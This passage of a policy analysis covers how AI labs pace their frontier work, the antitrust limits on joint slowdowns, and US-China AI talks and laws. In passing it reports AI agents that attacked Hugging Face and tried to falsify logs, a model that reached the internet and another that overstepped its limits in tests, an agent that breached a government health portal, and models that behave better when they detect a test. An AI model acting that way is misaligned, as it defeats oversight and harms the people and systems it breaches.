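Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. A 14-day wait would be about a sixth, and a 90-day wait that applied only to Anthropic could use up all of it. These figures are upper limits, since people and older models keep working during a delay, but they help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and asked for 60 to 90 for everyone.

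Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay proves much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough to start. Anthropic had also told investors in its 26 October share prospectus that the delay was to protect its models from theft, which any company would want to do. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

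By early December the companies' main acts of restraint stood as follows.

| What the company held back | What came before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: part of the training of its newest models | Attack on Hugging Face | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Attack on Hugging Face | Began on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training | Its models' breaches during tests | Halted for several weeks |
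| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its limits in tests | October launch dropped |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Due in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse needed improvement | Still on hold |

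The companies have only partly kept their promise on evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which reported in November that the company, with help from AI, was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Secrecy also hindered missile inspectors, and here it has limited even evaluators whom a company invited in.

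### Whether anyone slowed down because a rival did

The public record contains no clear case of a company slowing down because a competitor had. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and China's Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

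Product releases are an imperfect measure of how fast a company's research is moving. A model launched in November may have finished training months earlier, so a company could have slowed its research without any gap in its releases. Outsiders cannot tell from releases whether this happened, and neither could a rival that was willing to slow down in return.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if each soon sees what the other does. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, after training for twice as long as it had paused. A competitor that had paused in response and waited for OpenAI to announce its restart would have stayed paused three weeks too long. Anthropic's delay was equally hard to match, because few people knew of it until the company had missed its original date.

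OpenAI did copy one of Anthropic's promises, to admit evaluators. This fits Fernández Domingos and Han's tentative finding that people imitate a rival's safe choices as well as its unsafe ones. The promise was also relatively easy to make, since evaluators need not slow a company down. If evaluators eventually get enough access to confirm that a pause has begun or ended, companies will find it easier to copy each other's harder choices too.

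### What restraint cost

The clearest case of a company losing a customer through restraint is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was unrelated to a pause. Anthropic lost a government contract because it refused the Pentagon's terms. Axios reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. The refusal may have brought Anthropic new users, though chart rankings do not measure how much they paid.

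The losses from the pauses themselves are much less certain. Amodei claims that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models earlier in the year. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Both statements describe a plausible loss without measuring it.

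Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding the shares that same day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

If pausing for a few weeks really does a company little harm, that is encouraging for short safety checks but is weak evidence about longer pauses. Customers can keep using existing models for six weeks without noticing that the next one will be late. They would probably notice if a company stopped for a year while Google kept releasing a new model every week or two.

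### When rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but one that agrees with its rivals to slow down might. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

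Economically, a promise to develop AI more slowly looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually treat as illegal without weighing the reasons for it. Holland & Knight warn that if a court treats the promise this way, a safety justification is unlikely to save it. In a 1978 precedent, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

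AI companies can cooperate in other ways at less risk. Each can decide on its own to admit evaluators. They can fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, although Holland & Knight says the statutory protection for joint research is only partial. American authorities have previously said that companies may share cybersecurity information. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

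Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law. He was speaking for himself, but the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration.

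The companies also lack written guidance on collaborating with competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* explains that the authorities withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one by mid-year.

On 21 September, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. The new models that followed also make it hard to see what the slowdown consisted of. Even a weak case may discourage executives from discussing their timetables.

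European law raises the same problem. The EU's main rule against cartels expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement can escape the ban if, among other conditions, it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit and restricts competition no more than necessary. AI companies could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits everybody, but they would have to show that a joint slowdown was necessary and that it left enough competition between them.

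A law that slows every company avoids most of this, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be such a law.

### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

Critics of pacing suspect that it would mainly help the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

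The common rule in Gan's model doesn't change any company's odds of winning, so a company in second place might object to it.

The objection applies to some rules more than others. Audits and risk reports cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small, so they are a greater burden for a new one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that such burdens would strangle new companies. A waiting period like Anthropic's applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would narrow the gap by delaying the leaders while smaller companies carried on.

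An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the wait would recur with each new frontier model.

The independence of the evaluators matters too. The American Conservative reports that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must check and holds them liable for serious failures. If a public authority chose the AI evaluators and paid them from a levy on the industry, a company could not replace an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked.

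## What governments agreed and refused in 2025 and 2026

An American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a limit on all the leading developers would need an agreement between the two governments. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed only that their governments would talk about AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

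### Two names for one dialogue

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's account, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same commitments but calls the technology artificial intelligence.

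The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "superintelligence". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The choice of term would matter if the two countries wrote a binding rule, because a rule limited to superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, might not cover agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

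Neither text defines an incident or names the agencies that would run the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count as an incident.

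Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

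Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same in China, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger, but perhaps not under Chan's unless the breach harmed patients or services. A low threshold would produce many alerts, each of which might reveal a company's weaknesses to a rival, but a high one could allow a government to stay silent while an agent was still spreading.

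Triolo also pointed out that before either government could tell the other about serious incidents, it would have to make its own AI companies report them.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

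Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They talked about AI, but reports of the meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue, no exchange of testing methods and no date for opening the channel. If officials held the promised exchange, neither government has said what came of it.

Bessent announced the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

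Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Choosing to destroy a lorry is a military decision but hardly a major action, so under the second wording both armies could keep developing drones that choose such targets themselves.

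He added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably true of the narrower promise. Like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, that promise requires little of leaders, so it is weak evidence that either government would give up a weapon it wanted.

### A first step, or close to the last

The argument for the channel is that it could reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive infrastructure. A prompt, credible explanation could prevent retaliation without requiring either country to slow its research.

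Talking could also help both sides hold back if the race is a stag hunt. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could help make later ones possible.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, is less hopeful about what comes later. According to VOA, he thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

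Even the channel might not last through a crisis. The US and Chinese armed forces have met since 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that they resumed only in April 2024. If an AI channel also closed when relations were bad, it would be unavailable when a false alarm was most dangerous. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they share.

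A government can also use a working channel to give a false explanation, such as the Soviet claim that infected meat caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Neither text includes a way to check what the other side reports.

### Chips and the value of a lead

Both governments went on competing while they arranged these talks. The Genesis Mission and China's "AI Plus" plan continued, and China had set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) state fund for AI in January 2025. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about the agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to China News Service.

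The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, but not consistently. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, but by August it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Congress left a measure limiting chip sales to China out of the annual defence bill (Pakistan Today, *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025). Trump then said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Nearly a year later, the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.

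On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with American headquarters. Japan, where Tencent made its deal for 15,000 chips, is not on the list. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

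Defenders of the controls say that a country with a lead can take safety precautions without falling behind. Gan's model of a pause gives them some support, because an agreement in the model cannot hold if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead also gives him "more leeway" to approve talks.

The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach and to verify. Beijing has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it in second place, and Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a hostile rival that is slightly behind may be the most dangerous kind. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would not appear in American sales records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

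Trump and Xi met in November on the same day that the rule on overseas data centres took effect, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. Diplomacy seems to have softened the controls, though. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". But the two governments have so far asked little of each other in the talks. Beijing might be much less willing to ignore chip controls if Washington were also asking it to admit inspectors or halt a training run.

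A lead also gives time for safety only if someone uses it that way, an objection Rendall and colleagues made to Aschenbrenner's plan. The Trump administration's conduct in 2026 supports them. Before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His administration agreed the voluntary White House Accord with six companies, but it has proposed no pause or speed limit that would use part of America's lead for safety.

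### Laws that bind every competitor in a market

Governments have accepted more limits on AI domestically than in agreements with each other. A domestic law can apply to every company that sells in a market, including foreign ones.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

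| Law | In force | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
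| New York | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and keep their own promises. They do not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. By Gan's reasoning about the White House Accord, they leave the reward for speed unchanged. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

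The European Commission can go further and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Chinese and American developers would face the same order, so neither would gain a lead in Europe by ignoring the danger. But a company can release a model elsewhere first, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some versions of its Llama models out of Europe. The EU's AI Act also mostly exempts research before a model goes on sale. It exempts military systems too, so, like drug approval, it cannot stop a government that wants a weapon.

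Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The hazard is local, but the law shows how a legislature can bar one medical use of AI and leave others open. The line is still hard to draw, because a company that advertises an AI therapist is easy to identify, but a general chatbot may give a distressed user much the same conversation.

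There has been little enforcement of the frontier laws so far. The first public dispute under California's law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can avoid such disputes by promising less. The fines are also small. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would lose 0.2 per cent of it to a $1 million fine.

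State laws may not survive either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The reporting duties are probably the most useful part of these laws for relations with China, because they could supply the information that Triolo says an incident channel needs. At present they would supply it unreliably. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so the law might have required a report, though lawyers could dispute that. Reports go to California's emergency services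 office, which has no channel to the Chinese government.

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to register many of their models and pass a security assessment. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so the requirement is weak evidence that Beijing would restrict a capability it considered useful.

### Red lines and who accepted them

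A red line is something that no developer or state may do, whatever the gain. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

At a summit in Seoul two months later, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and a company can easily revise such a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it retreated from its promise to pause.

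The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It gave examples, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a month later, proposed one specific limit, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

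Some of these limits would require governments to give up much more than others. No government wants an AI system that deceives its own operators, so a ban on deception is easy to accept, but deception is hard to measure because some models behave better when they detect a test. Governments would also give up little by banning AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons, and developers already use filters to block such help. A prohibition on superintelligence would stop both countries from pursuing what many people expect to be the largest prize. It would probably be easier to monitor than a ban on particular uses, but it is the limit Washington is least likely to accept.

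American officials have generally rejected international governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only advise. Trump did make one offer on verification, telling the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but he gave no details.

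China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as a spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. This position is more welcoming than the American one, but it has required little of China, because none of the UN bodies created so far can inspect a Chinese data centre or stop a Chinese company from training a model.

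As of early December 2026, weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the nearest thing to a red line between the United States and China is their promise about the human role in military decisions. Both governments have shown that they will talk, and have said they will notify each other of incidents. No promise to the other has yet led either government to hold back a system it wanted to deploy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in the middle of the month. If they define an incident there, the next escape of an AI agent across a border will show whether the government responsible notifies the other.
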